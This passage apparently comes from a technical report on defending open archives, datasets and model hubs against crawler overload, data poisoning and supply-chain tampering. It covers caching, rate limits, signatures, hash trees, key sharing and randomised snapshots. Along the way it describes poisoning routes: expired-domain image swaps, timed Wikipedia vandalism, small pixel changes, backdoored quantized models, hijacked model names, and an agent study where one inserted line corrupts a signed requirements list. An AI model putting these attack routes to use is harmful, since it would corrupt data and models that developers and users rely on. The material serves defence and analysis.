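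The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so large collaborations can get around it by having different members take turns, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them, while someone who works alone can submit two. Avasthi objects that rejected papers count towards the limit and that the moderators' spare time now determines how much science gets posted. The objection has some force, since the cap delays a productive researcher's third paper of the month as much as a spammer's. Without a cap, though, the moderators' time would still limit how much gets posted, and papers would wait in the queue.

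SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, took the blunter measure of turning away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. It did so to relieve its moderators and give itself time to write a policy, according to its director, Cohen (2026). It still accepted some empirical studies of AI in society, case by case, but the pause denied service to everyone else writing about AI.

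### Caches, bulk downloads and extra copies

A website can often make requests cheaper to answer instead of turning visitors away. If a cache answers a share h of all requests, only

λ × (1 − h)

requests per second reach the main servers. Suppose that a site receives 1,000 requests a second, its cache answers 95% of them, and its main servers can handle 100 a second. They receive 50, so they have capacity to spare. A crawler then starts to request 60 pages a second that nobody else has read lately. Total traffic has risen by only 6%, but the main servers now receive 110 requests a second, and the queue never clears.

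Caching also works less well when a popular page keeps changing. When Pope Leo XIV was announced on 8 May 2025, readers went to Wikipedia while editors were constantly adding to the article, and each edit made the cached copies out of date. The site could serve slightly old copies during such a surge, but readers might then see errors or vandalism for longer.

Bulk downloads let a developer get an entire resource in a few large files. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia when it offers so many bulk downloads. Developers still crawl such sites, probably because they already have software that works on any website and would have to adapt it to use each site's files. One institution in Weinberg's survey rejected the idea of a separate feed for bots because it suspected that developers want pages as people see them, layout included.

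The files also go out of date, so Wikipedia's monthly ones are of little use to a chatbot that needs today's news. Wikimedia sells more current data to help pay for its servers, but a small museum is unlikely to find paying customers.

A mirror is a full copy of a resource on another organisation's servers. If each of two copies is unreachable 1% of the time, and they fail independently, both are unreachable at once 0.01% of the time. But mirrors that use the same cloud company or firewall service can fail together. A mirror also needs storage and can become out of date.

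Peer-to-peer sharing goes further, because everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. Suppose 100 people want a one-terabyte dataset from a server that can send 1.25 gigabytes a second. The server alone would need about 22 hours to send all the copies. If each downloader also uploads 100 megabytes a second, the total speed rises to 11.25 gigabytes a second, and the job could take as little as two and a half hours. Because capacity grows with the number of downloaders, a popular file is hard to overload.

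Peer-to-peer sharing does little to keep an unpopular dataset available, because few people will be online to share it. It also suits large, fixed files much better than a site with millions of changing pages. Since the pieces of a file come from strangers, each downloader needs a trustworthy list of hashes to check them against.

Extra copies matter most where many people depend on one platform. A program that downloads its model from Hugging Face every time it starts will fail whenever the platform is unreachable, even if its own servers are working. Thousands of projects may be exposed, and Nguyen and colleagues counted only those that name a flagged model. An intruder with administrator rights, like the one in July 2026, might be able to shut down such a platform without sending it any unusual traffic.

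The simplest protection is for each project to keep its own copy of the models and data it needs. This uses disk space, and somebody has to check for updates and withdrawn files.

### Rate limits and proof-of-work

A rate limit caps how many requests each visitor can make in a given time. It works well against a single careless script but badly against bots that spread their requests over many internet addresses, because sites usually recognise visitors by address. Weinberg's respondents described bots that used hundreds of thousands or even millions of addresses. Suppose a site that can handle 100 requests a second allows each address one request a minute. Bots using 6,000 addresses could take up its whole capacity without breaking the limit, while all the students at a university whose network shares one address would get only one request a minute between them.

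Proof-of-work requires each visitor to do a small computation, whatever address they use. The site sends the browser a random challenge, and the browser must find, by trial and error, a number that, combined with the challenge, gives a hash whose first d bits are zero. Each try succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2^d, so the browser needs 2^d tries on average, while the site can check the answer with one hash. If a processor core makes a million tries a second, a d of 20 takes about a second on average.

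For a large scraper, the price is trivial. At one core-second each, ten million pages take

10,000,000 / 3,600 ≈ 2,778 core-hours

or about $83 at an assumed price of 3 cents per core-hour. To raise the bill to $83,000, the site would have to demand 1,000 core-seconds per page, and a reader whose browser used one core would wait nearly 17 minutes. Owners of old phones would wait longer. A site can spare its readers by letting a browser that has solved one challenge open many pages, but a bot can do the same. If one solution covered 1,000 pages, the scraper would pay about 8 cents in total.

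A deliberate attacker would not pay much either. If each request takes one core-second, filling a capacity of 100 requests a second takes 100 cores. These cost $3 an hour, or nothing if the attacker uses hijacked machines.

Another reason proof-of-work may help in practice is that solving the challenge normally requires JavaScript, which much of the resource-intensive bot traffic that Wikimedia measured did not run. Those bots would fail whatever the difficulty, at least until their owners switched to software that runs JavaScript. Search engines, archiving services and people who browse without JavaScript can fail the same test, so the site has to make exceptions for them or lose them. Duke University Libraries piloted one proof-of-work tool, an open-source firewall called Anubis, and published a report in June 2025 that Amell lists among resources for archives.

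### Blocking and the people it shuts out

The mildest form of blocking is to ask crawlers, through a file called robots.txt, to leave parts of a site alone. For decades, most of them complied. Almost all of Weinberg's respondents mentioned updating their robots.txt files, but none found that it made much difference to the traffic. Some bots do follow the file, so a site that relies on it mainly turns away the better-behaved ones.

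Institutions can use firewalls to enforce a refusal of access. Those in the survey blocked individual IP addresses, the networks of particular cloud companies and sometimes all traffic from a place. After a surge in traffic from Dublin, one institution blocked only visitors from there whose software did not identify itself properly, so that people in Dublin could still get through. Others blocked all traffic from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil.

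However, bots can get around country blocks by switching to networks elsewhere. Someone who works on PSIref, a free index of scholarly literature, commented under The Scholarly Kitchen's interview that the index had blocked most networks in and around China, and that the bots then came back through other countries, including Singapore, Hong Kong, Brazil and Germany. If the same has happened to other sites, some of the countries they blocked may only have been routes for the bots, while readers there have lost access. The commenter also recommends decoy pages that trap crawlers.

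Many archives therefore pay a specialist company to distinguish people from bots. Cloudflare, the most popular choice in Weinberg's survey, filters traffic before it reaches a site. Several institutions saw a clear improvement. One still saw the surges on its Cloudflare dashboard, but they no longer disrupted its service.

Such filters also block legitimate users. Cloudflare's service misidentified a school as a bot and cut it off from one collection, and the collection's staff could only tell the school to contact Cloudflare. Another commenter on the interview noted that many libraries route their readers through Amazon's cloud, which bots also use, so a filter can lock out a whole library. Staff learn of these errors only when someone reports them, and a reader who sees an error page may leave without reporting it.

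Defences against crawlers can also block useful ones. UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* explains that people find the contents of research archives mainly through search engines and other indexing services, all of which rely on crawlers. An archive that blocks them stays online but becomes hard to find. COAR reported that some institutions had unintentionally blocked aggregators, indexing services and directories. Amell cites a case in which Cloudflare's filter stopped the Internet Archive from saving copies of MIT Press's open-access pages. If those pages disappear, there may be no copy. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, adds that journalists and researchers use crawlers, for instance to find security flaws or investigate discrimination.

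Blocking crawlers may even make training data worse. Li and colleagues found that independent news outlets have blocked them. A propaganda site that wants AI companies to copy its content has no reason to do the same.

Relying on one filtering company creates a further risk, because if Cloudflare fails, thousands of otherwise unrelated sites can become unreachable at once. Some of Weinberg's respondents feared that they would need the company forever, and that its popularity would encourage bot makers to concentrate on defeating it. They also had no independent way to check its figures on the bots it claimed to stop. One institution hosted on Amazon's cloud paid Amazon for protection against bots that were also running on Amazon's machines.

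A login page would stop many crawlers, but few institutions wanted one. They doubted it would work for long, and requiring even a free account conflicts with their aim of making collections available to everyone. Buying more capacity keeps a site open to all, but the expense is ongoing. One company that hosts collections for other institutions had already raised its fees by 10% to cover the extra traffic. COAR's later guidance for archives concludes that there is no "silver bullet", according to the announcement in Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots*.

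Many of these mistakes happen because a site cannot reliably recognise the crawlers it wants. A crawler normally sends its name with each request, but another program can send the same name and pass as Google's crawler, for example. Blocking by name therefore fails against bots that give a false one. It would be safer to admit only crawlers that sign their requests with a secret key, which an impostor would not have.

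## Hashes, signatures and encrypted access

A curator can sign a dataset much as a crawler can sign a request. In practice, the curator signs only the dataset's cryptographic hash, so this protection starts with detecting changes.

### Checking each item

The usual hash function is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The maintainer of an image index computes a hash for each image at the time of collection:

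h_i = H(x_i)

H is SHA-256 and x_i is the image at address i. The index lists h_i next to the address and caption. When a user later downloads an image x_i′ from that address, the download tool keeps it only if

H(x_i′) = h_i

If the index is genuine and the download tool checks each image against its hash in the index, someone who buys an expired domain cannot substitute a different image undetected. This rules out split-view poisoning. For both PubFig and FaceScrub, Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the dataset's six most popular download scripts could check hashes.

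An exact check also discards images whose changes are harmless. For CC-3M (Conceptual Captions), Carlini and colleagues compared the original 3.3 million images from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. The other 1.8 million had changed, probably in most cases because a website had resized or recompressed them. A user who accepted only exact matches would have kept a third of the original dataset. The loss is unlikely to be random, since sites that often redesign their pages will lose more images than sites left untouched for years.

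The tool could keep more images by using a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses a picture. It would accept any image whose hash is close enough to the original's. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested three widely used perceptual hashes, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. They held up fairly well when the attacker was limited in both how much they could distort the image and how many attempts they could make. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes an add-on that strengthens existing perceptual hashes, and tests it on eight of them.

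Both papers are mainly about evasion, in which someone alters a known picture until its hash no longer matches. A poisoner instead wants a harmful picture whose hash still matches, and small changes may be enough to produce one. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) damaged image classifiers by changing each pixel of some training images by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. A check that ignores small differences may well let such images through. Carlini and colleagues reject perceptual hashes as a defence for much the same reason.

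Zahálka recommends keeping spare copies of the data and comparing exact hashes. This works for an organisation that stores its own data, if it keeps the reference hashes where an intruder cannot replace them. It does not help someone who has only an index and wants the 1.8 million changed images.

### Hash trees

The list of hashes for a billion items takes up 32 gigabytes. Someone who wants a single item from a mirror would have to download the whole list or trust the mirror to give the right hash. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this by condensing the list into one hash. With four items, the maintainer hashes the item hashes in pairs and then hashes the two results:

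h_12 = H(h_1 ‖ h_2)

h_34 = H(h_3 ‖ h_4)

root = H(h_12 ‖ h_34)

The sign ‖ means that one hash directly follows the other. The maintainer publishes only the root. To check item 3, a user needs the item, h_4 and h_12. The user computes h_3 from the item, combines it with h_4 to get h_34, combines h_12 with h_34, and compares the result with the published root. The mirror itself can supply h_4 and h_12, because false values would lead to a different root.

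Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the tree. For a billion items,

log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9

so the tree has 30 levels, and the user needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A trillion items would need only 40 hashes. Updates are cheap too, since a maintainer who changes one item has to recompute only the hashes between that item and the root.

A hash tree depends on the order of the items, which is inconvenient in training because developers shuffle their data. For *Sentry* (2025), a tool that checks data and models as they load into a graphics processor, Gan and Ghodsi used a lattice hash instead. It turns each item into a row of numbers and adds up the rows:

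S = Σ_i h(x_i) mod q

Here "mod q" means that each number starts again from zero when it reaches q. The total is the same whatever order the items are added in, and a curator can remove an item by subtracting its row. If a dataset combines several sources, Sentry keeps a separate total for each source and compares it with the total signed by that source.

The total is complete only after every item has loaded, so a developer may not learn of a mismatch until the model has trained once on the altered data. Sentry's totals are also only 64 bytes long, which may be too short to stop a forger who can choose many items and search for a set with the correct total.

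### The cost of checking

Checking a file once, after the download, takes little time. If a processor core hashes one gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte dataset takes about 17 minutes to check, compared with nearly three hours to download at 100 megabytes a second. But a single check misses later changes to the files, such as those made by the intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, a case that Gan and Ghodsi cite. They therefore want data and models to be checked each time they are loaded.

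That can be slow on an ordinary processor. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function. Gan and Ghodsi also measured how much of the time spent on loading and preparing data went on checking it:

| Dataset | Ordinary processor | Sentry on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 41% | 13% |
| HellaSwag (text) | 76% | 5% |

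If checking takes 76% of the time, the work takes more than four times as long as it would without checking. With Sentry, the overhead looks low enough for routine use. However, these datasets are small, with about 50,000 images and 40,000 texts, and the percentages exclude training. Storing a hash for every item added 6.5% to the size of CIFAR-10 and 5% to that of HellaSwag. The increase would be proportionally smaller for longer documents.

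### Pinning a version

A hash also identifies exactly which version of a file someone is using, whereas the owner of a name can point it at something else. In March 2026, an attacker with a stolen credential redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of a component that runs the security scanner Trivy. *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that the tags then led to code that stole information before running the expected scan. A project that fetched the component by one of these tags got the malicious code, even if it had used the same tag safely for months.

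Model names can also pass to a new owner. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a Hugging Face account that no longer existed. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* describes how an attacker could take over such a name, so that a program still using "author/model" would download whatever the attacker had put there. Expired domains pose a similar problem, but registering a Hugging Face account is free.

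Users can remedy both by pinning, which means requesting a file by its hash. On Hugging Face, they can give the identifier of an exact commit (a saved state of the repository) instead of "main", which refers to the newest version. Cesarano and Monperrus mention two tools, DVC and lakeFS, that do the same for datasets by tying each training run to an unchanging snapshot.

The drawback of pinning is that a pinned project does not receive corrections either. A team that pinned FineWeb before its curators fixed the deduplication bug would still have the faulty snapshots. Someone has to decide when to move to a newer version and inspect that version first.

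### Signatures and public logs

A user who gets both a file and its hash from the same compromised website learns nothing by comparing them. A digital signature helps because an intruder who controls the website still lacks the publisher's secret key. The publisher lists every file with its hash in a manifest M and signs the manifest's hash:

σ = Sign(secret key, H(M))

Anyone can then run

Verify(public key, H(M), σ)

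which succeeds only if the signature σ came from the matching secret key and nobody has changed the manifest since. The user also checks each file against the manifest.

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key approved exactly these files, but not who made them or whether they are any good. For example, NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. That signature proves that the copy came from NVIDIA, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right files from Meta.

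The user also needs the right public key. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the company's certificate, which contains the public key, from the same catalogue service as the models. An intruder in control of that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A user who kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change, but one who downloaded a fresh copy every time would not.

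Publishers also have to look after their secret keys for years, and many projects have nobody to do that. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a model:

1. The developer, or the program that trains the model, proves its identity through an existing account.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
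3. The signature and certificate go into a public log.
4. The developer uploads the model along with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

The certificate soon expires, but the log shows that the signing happened while it was valid. The log is an append-only hash tree, so outsiders can detect deleted or altered entries.

The log makes it visible when a rogue insider releases models in a company's name, but it does not prevent the release, although Sigstore writes that it does. If a university's account signs a model that nobody there made, the log entry reveals the misuse, provided somebody at the university is watching the log. Users who download the model before anyone notices will see a valid signature.

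Carlini and colleagues propose a similar public log for dataset indexes, which would record the address, caption and hash of each item. At present, a dishonest maintainer, or an intruder using the maintainer's account, could give one company a different index from everyone else, and each copy would look correct. With the log, the company could check that it had the same index as other users.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has standardised a format for signing AI models. Version 1.0 of its signing tool came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers a manifest of weights, settings and other files, which can include datasets. The signature is a separate file,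 so publishers can add one without repackaging anything. They can sign with Sigstore, with a company's certificates or with an ordinary key pair.

A signature protects only the files that the publisher includes in the manifest. Arif and colleagues found that signing only the weights did not stop their attack, because the wrapper script and settings file were not signed. Signing the whole bundle, and checking it each time the model runs, would have stopped it. They add that open platforms rarely do this, because people treat the script and settings file as code that anyone may edit.

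### Use of signatures in 2025 and 2026

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, and it calls itself the first major model hub to do so. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing format, has said that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. There seems to be no count of signed models on Hugging Face, a hub that matters more because far more people upload there.

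Better figures exist for software. PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages, hosts most of those that AI developers use. Packages there can carry an attestation, a signed statement of where a file came from. According to PyPI (2025), 17% of uploads that year had one. More than 20% of files were uploaded through trusted publishing, in which an automated release job proves its identity to PyPI instead of storing a long-lived password. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard tool on GitHub produce attestations by default and have no keys to manage. The two percentages are close, so most trusted uploads probably carry an attestation, and maintainers seem willing to sign when it takes no extra work.

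*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits (saved changes to code) and found that 17.59% were signed. Some of these signatures were automatic, because GitHub signs changes that people make on its website. Nearly 99% of the signatures used PGP, which is much older than Sigstore, and only 0.02% were of the type that includes Sigstore's. The 0.02% figure is a poor guide to recent use, since the collection covers many years and Sigstore is new.

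An attestation protects a user only if somebody checks it. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains one way to automate the check. A project's lock file, which lists the exact packages it uses, can record how each package is normally published. If an attacker with a stolen password uploads a release directly, the usual attestation will be missing, and the lock file's users can see that something is wrong. Attestations can also help after an attack. Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* reports that when attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, investigators could trace what had happened because the project used attestations.

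### Signed weights and the files people run

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits into less memory. Fogel and colleagues point out that developers usually release only the full-size model, and volunteers make the quantized files. The developer's signature does not cover these files. A volunteer can sign a quantized file, but the signature would be just as valid if the volunteer had added a backdoor.

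The best check would be to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied whether outsiders can do this for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. The original weights and other inputs were available for 148, but nobody had recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, and the GGUF format has no field for these.

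The result is evidence of poor record-keeping, not tampering. When Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four well-documented repositories, the published information was never enough to reproduce the most popular type of file. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files were identical on a common type of processor, and five of the eight on another. One compiler setting made the results agree on all the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. Volunteers can exactly rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. Quantized models could probably get much closer to that rate if the conversion software used that compiler setting by default and recorded the other settings.

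Without an exact match, a verifier has to judge whether the differences look like tampering. Liu and Tsai used statistical tests for this, which caught changes scattered evenly over more than about 0.2% of the weights but missed a targeted change to one part of the model. Even an exact match proves only that nobody tampered with the weights during conversion. A backdoor already in the original weights will usually survive the conversion.

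Users cannot check the original weights by repeating the training, because training the same model twice does not produce identical files. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that users cannot tell from a hash whether a developer trained a model as its attestation describes. If a developer states that a model was never trained on a certain poisoned dataset, users can verify who made the statement but not whether it is true.

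### Valid signatures on harmful files

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files, all with valid attestations, in 42 packages from TanStack, a group of popular tools for building websites. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used framework for documenting how software is built, traced what happened.

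The attackers submitted a proposed change to TanStack's code. An automated test ran the change with more rights than an outsider's code should have, and the change left malicious files in a cache that the release job also used. When the release job started, it loaded those files, which took the job's identity token from memory. The attackers used the token to sign and publish their packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and its usual release job, so comparing them with the expected publisher would not have revealed the attack.

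The SLSA framework has a higher level of protection, which TanStack's build system did not meet. It requires that one build cannot affect another and that no build can reach the signing key. The SLSA project argues that this would have stopped the attack. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the argument is convincing because the attack only worked on a system that lacked both protections. The project also concedes that no framework of this kind can tell whether the code in a properly isolated build is malicious.

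Two failed release jobs were a simpler warning sign. The malicious packages appeared while both jobs were still running. An alert for packages from failed jobs could have shortened the attack by hours.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested the same weakness in teams of AI agents. One agent extracted a task's requirements into a list and signed it, and the others worked from it. The researchers inserted a corrupting line before the agent signed the list. With the model gpt-oss-20b, the rate of unsafe results rose from 11.1% to 63.9%, and the signed list was corrupt in all 23 unsafe cases. With GPT-5.6-luna, the rate rose from 8.3% to 75%, though on only 12 tasks. The signatures worked as designed, since nobody changed the lists after signing. The paper recommends taking requirements only from verified sources, or checking the list before anyone signs it.

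Datasets have the same problem, since a signed Wikipedia snapshot would still contain any false edit made just before the copying.

### Limiting who can write

Most open resources let anyone read them, so their credentials mainly control who can change them. Like credentials on the platforms' own servers, these should expire quickly and grant only narrow rights. For instance, a curator's upload program might get a token that can add files to one dataset for 15 minutes but cannot delete anything or open other repositories. The TanStack attackers got around limits of this kind by working inside the release job, where they could use the token immediately.

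Login accounts need protection too, because whoever controls one can usually create new credentials. According to PyPI, more than 52% of its active users have a second login step that resists phishing. PyPI also checks regularly for expired domains, because someone who buys the expired domain of a maintainer's email address could receive the maintainer's mail and reset the password.

All these measures still let one person's account publish a release. A project can instead require approval from k of its n maintainers. Suppose that Amina, Ben and Chloe maintain a dataset of medical questions, and that download tools accept a new version only if at least two of them have signed its manifest. The case then runs as follows:

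1. A thief copies Ben's key, changes 250 documents and signs the new manifest.
2. The release has one valid signature, so the tools reject it.
3. Amina and Chloe see the failed attempt and sign a new list of keys in which Ben has a fresh one. Changing the list also takes two signatures, so the thief could not have used Ben's key to remove Amina.
4. Tools that receive the new list ignore the stolen key. A tool with the old list still counts it, but only as one of the two it needs.

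If Chloe had lost her own key a week earlier, Amina could not have published or replaced anyone's key until the project's users accepted a new list of keys by some other route. The thief could not have published either. In general, a k-of-n rule withstands up to k − 1 stolen keys and n − k lost ones.

If a thief steals each key with probability p in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get enough keys is

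P = Σ_(j=k to n) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j keys out of n. The chance of losing too many keys follows from the same formula, with n − k + 1 in place of k. With a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss for each key, the results are:

| Rule | Thieves can publish | Maintainers cannot publish |
|---|---|---|
| One maintainer alone | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
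| Any 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Many projects in effect follow the second rule, since they give several people full rights so that someone is always available. Each extra person makes theft more likely. Requiring two signatures out of three would cut the risk about twentyfold if thefts were independent. In practice the benefit is smaller, because three maintainers who use the same password manager or release system can lose all their keys in one attack.

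The thief may also not need a second key, because he or she could pose as Ben and ask Amina to approve a routine update, which she might sign without looking. Amina cannot read a million documents, but she can run the curation program herself and compare the hash of her result with the one she is asked to sign. That works only if the program produces identical files on both machines, which is another reason to eliminate the kind of variation that Liu and Tsai found. SLSA describes a similar arrangement for software, in which independent "rebuilders" produce the same package. Approving only the source code would not have helped TanStack's users, because the malicious files were added after that stage.

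### Encrypted releases

Some data should not be open to everyone, such as benchmark answers or medical records that only approved researchers may see. The curator encrypts the files once with a random data key, then encrypts that key separately for each approved user with the user's public key. The data key is only 32 bytes, so adding a user takes almost no work even if the dataset is a terabyte.

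Encryption can keep a benchmark's answers from ordinary crawlers even if its makers publish the password next to the file, because a crawler copies the encrypted file without decrypting it. A developer who wants to cheat can still use the password.

The curators may not want any one of them to be able to release the data key alone. They can split it with a method called secret sharing. For a 2-of-n rule, the curator chooses a random number a and computes

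f(x) = s + a × x mod p

where s is the key and p is a large prime number. The first maintainer gets f(1), the second f(2) and so on. Two points determine a line, so any two maintainers can work out f(0), which is s. One point fits every possible key equally well, so a thief with a single share learns nothing about it. For larger values of k, the curator uses a curve that takes k points to determine. The weak moment comes when the maintainers combine their shares, since the whole key then exists on one machine and malware there could copy it.

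Encryption alone does not stop approved users from tampering with the data. They all hold the same data key, so any of them could decrypt the dataset, change it and encrypt it again, and the result would look genuine to the others. The curator therefore still has to sign the files.

The greater weakness is that a user who has decrypted the data can pass it on. If each of 200 approved users has a 1% chance of leaking it, by carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is

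1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

The curator can refuse to give a user the key to the next version, but cannot take back the key to the current one. Encryption therefore suits data that only a few people need, or that must stay secret only briefly, such as the questions for a competition next month.

### Signed requests and anonymous credentials

Websites can use signatures to recognise crawlers they want to admit. The operator of a crawler publishes a public key on its domain and signs each request. The signature covers the name of the site and the time, so a copied signature soon expires and is useless on another site. The site downloads the key once and checks every signature against it. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, defines how to sign web requests this way.

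With this system, an archive could admit the Internet Archive's crawler without admitting every program that uses its name. It could also set a limit for each crawler, however many addresses it uses. A signature shows only who runs the crawler, so the site still has to decide whom to trust. Signing does little against the swarms that take sites offline, because their operators can leave their requests unsigned, and a site that refused all unsigned requests would shut out nearly all its human readers.

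People could sign their requests too, but then the site would have a record of everything each person reads. Anonymous credentials allow a limit without such a record. Suppose a library wants to give each member 100 page views a day at an archive. For each view, the member's software picks a random serial number, which has the hash m, and hides it with another random number r:

b = m × r^e mod N

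N and e are the library's public key. The library sees only b, which looks random. It checks that the member has not used up the day's allowance, then applies its secret key d:

b^d = m^d × r mod N

The software divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on a number that the library has never seen. To open a page, the software sends the archive the serial number and this signature. The archive checks the signature with the public key and checks that nobody has used the serial number before. Even if the library and the archive compared records, the numbers would not link the page to the member.

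The privacy is weaker in practice than in theory. If only three members collect tokens on one day, the archive can narrow a request down to those three. If someone uses a token seconds after receiving it, the timing may link it to them, and their internet address may identify them anyway. A dishonest library could also sign each member's tokens with a different key. If the library has to publish its keys in a public log, members can check that they all have the same one.

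Anonymous tokens also limit abuse less strictly than named accounts. A member can give or sell tokens to a bot's owner, and the archive has no way to detect this. A person with 50 memberships gets 5,000 views a day, so the limit depends on how strictly the library checks who may join.

Checking credentials also gives attackers something new to overload. Suppose a processor core can verify 10,000 signatures a second. An attacker who sends 20,000 requests a second with random signatures keeps two cores busy, and real users have to wait. A site can first discard requests with an unknown key or an old date, which takes far less work than verifying a signature. But an attacker can copy a well-known crawler's key name and use the current time, so the site has to verify the signature to detect the forgery.

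A central server that users must ask for the data key each time they open a dataset is more fragile still, because an attack that disables it locks them out of files on their own disks. Users can still check signatures during such an attack if they have kept the public keys they need. A model signed through Sigstore comes with its certificate and proof of logging, so users can check its signature without contacting the log.

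Where a live check is unavoidable, the operator has to decide in advance what happens when it stops working. If the site lets everyone in, an attacker can get past the check by overloading it, but if it turns everyone away, the same attack shuts down the whole resource. For an open dataset, a reasonable compromise is to let people keep reading the data during a failure but suspend uploads and edits, since a delayed upload usually does less harm than a tampered file.

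## Hiding valuable data and collection schedules

Limits on who can write to a dataset do nothing about an attacker who edits a public page shortly before a curator copies it. That attacker has to know which page to edit and when. Obfuscation withholds this kind of knowledge, and a curator can withhold it in four ways:

| What the curator hides | What the attacker no longer knows | How the attacker might learn it |
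|---|---|---|
| Content, such as benchmark answers | What a correct answer is | Leaks, copies on other sites, a published password |
| The role of some data, such as a trusted sample for checking contributions | Which items are the checks | Oddities of format, many trial submissions |
| The time of collection | When a short-lived edit has to be in place | A regular timetable, live progress reports, server logs |
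| The real target among decoys | Which files, pages or keys matter | Signs that nobody uses the decoys |

### Copying articles in random order

Frontrunning works on Wikipedia because the snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues suggested a random order instead. If a false edit stays up for D hours and the whole run takes T hours, the article's copying time falls within those D hours with probability D/T. The share of articles that escape is

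1 − D/T

Editors of the English Wikipedia take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so a run of 24 hours would protect

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

Half of all reversals happen within about five minutes, so most of the danger comes from the minority of edits that last much longer. An edit made just as the run starts has a 0.3% chance of entering the snapshot if editors undo it in five minutes, a 50% chance if they take 12 hours, and a 100% chance if they take more than a day.

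The 6.5% success rate that the same study calculated for the fixed order was a deliberately low estimate, so the remaining 10% does not mean that a random order would help the attacker. About a third of reversals took longer than the hour or so within which an attacker could time an edit. By that rougher measure, a random order would cut the attacker's chance from about one in three to one in ten.

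For the English Wikipedia, this would have required little change, because a run already took nearly a day. A small Wikipedia that takes an hour to copy would have to stretch its run, since under the formula no articles are protected when T is shorter than D. A run of 48 hours would protect about 95% of articles, but they would be copied up to two days apart, so related articles might contradict each other. Live progress reports would also have to leave out which article comes next.

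If Wikimedia's newer export gives all articles a single cut-off, there is no article order to randomise. Wikimedia could instead pick the cut-off at random from the whole month. T is then 720 hours, and an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has a 0.35% chance of being included in the export. The files could still come out on a fixed date, though their contents would be up to a month older.

A secret collection schedule hinders only people who control a page briefly. A website's owner can leave a false page up all month, or wait for the crawler to identify itself and send it a different page from the one human readers see.

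### Holding a snapshot for review

Carlini and colleagues also proposed that the curator freeze a copy, wait, and apply any reversals made in the meantime before releasing it. On the English Wikipedia, waiting five minutes would catch 50% of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, and waiting a day would catch 90%.

During the wait, only changes by trusted moderators are applied to the frozen copy. Otherwise an attacker could use the review period to delete true passages from it. One day is a small delay for a file that appears only once or twice a month.

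Random ordering and delay each stop about 90% of vandalism, but delay is the stronger defence. An edit that is reverted after 12 hours has a 50% chance of getting past a random order, but a one-day delay always catches it. Delay also works if the attacker knows the collection schedule.

Repeated edits weaken a random order badly. If an attacker uses several accounts to restore a false sentence three times, and each of the four versions lasts 2.5 hours, the sentence is up for 10 of the 24 hours and has a 42% chance of getting in. Restoring it after a freeze achieves nothing, because the frozen copy no longer takes edits from strangers. But the attacker can try again in other articles or in later months. With an independent 10% chance each time, seven attempts give

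1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

Both methods protect neglected articles poorly. If nobody corrects an article for 20 hours, a random order protects it only 17% of the time. Neither method helps if nobody looks at it for three days. Attackers can target such articles, or languages with few moderators. They can also write errors that a reviewer would accept as true.

Common Crawl has no moderators to review its pages. For such data, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop someone who buys one expired domain, but probably not the Pravda network, which has about 150 sites.

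### Private answers and published passwords

A benchmark can lose its value without anyone changing the file. If a model has trained on the questions and answers, its score no longer measures ability. Researchers call this contamination, and it is usually accidental.

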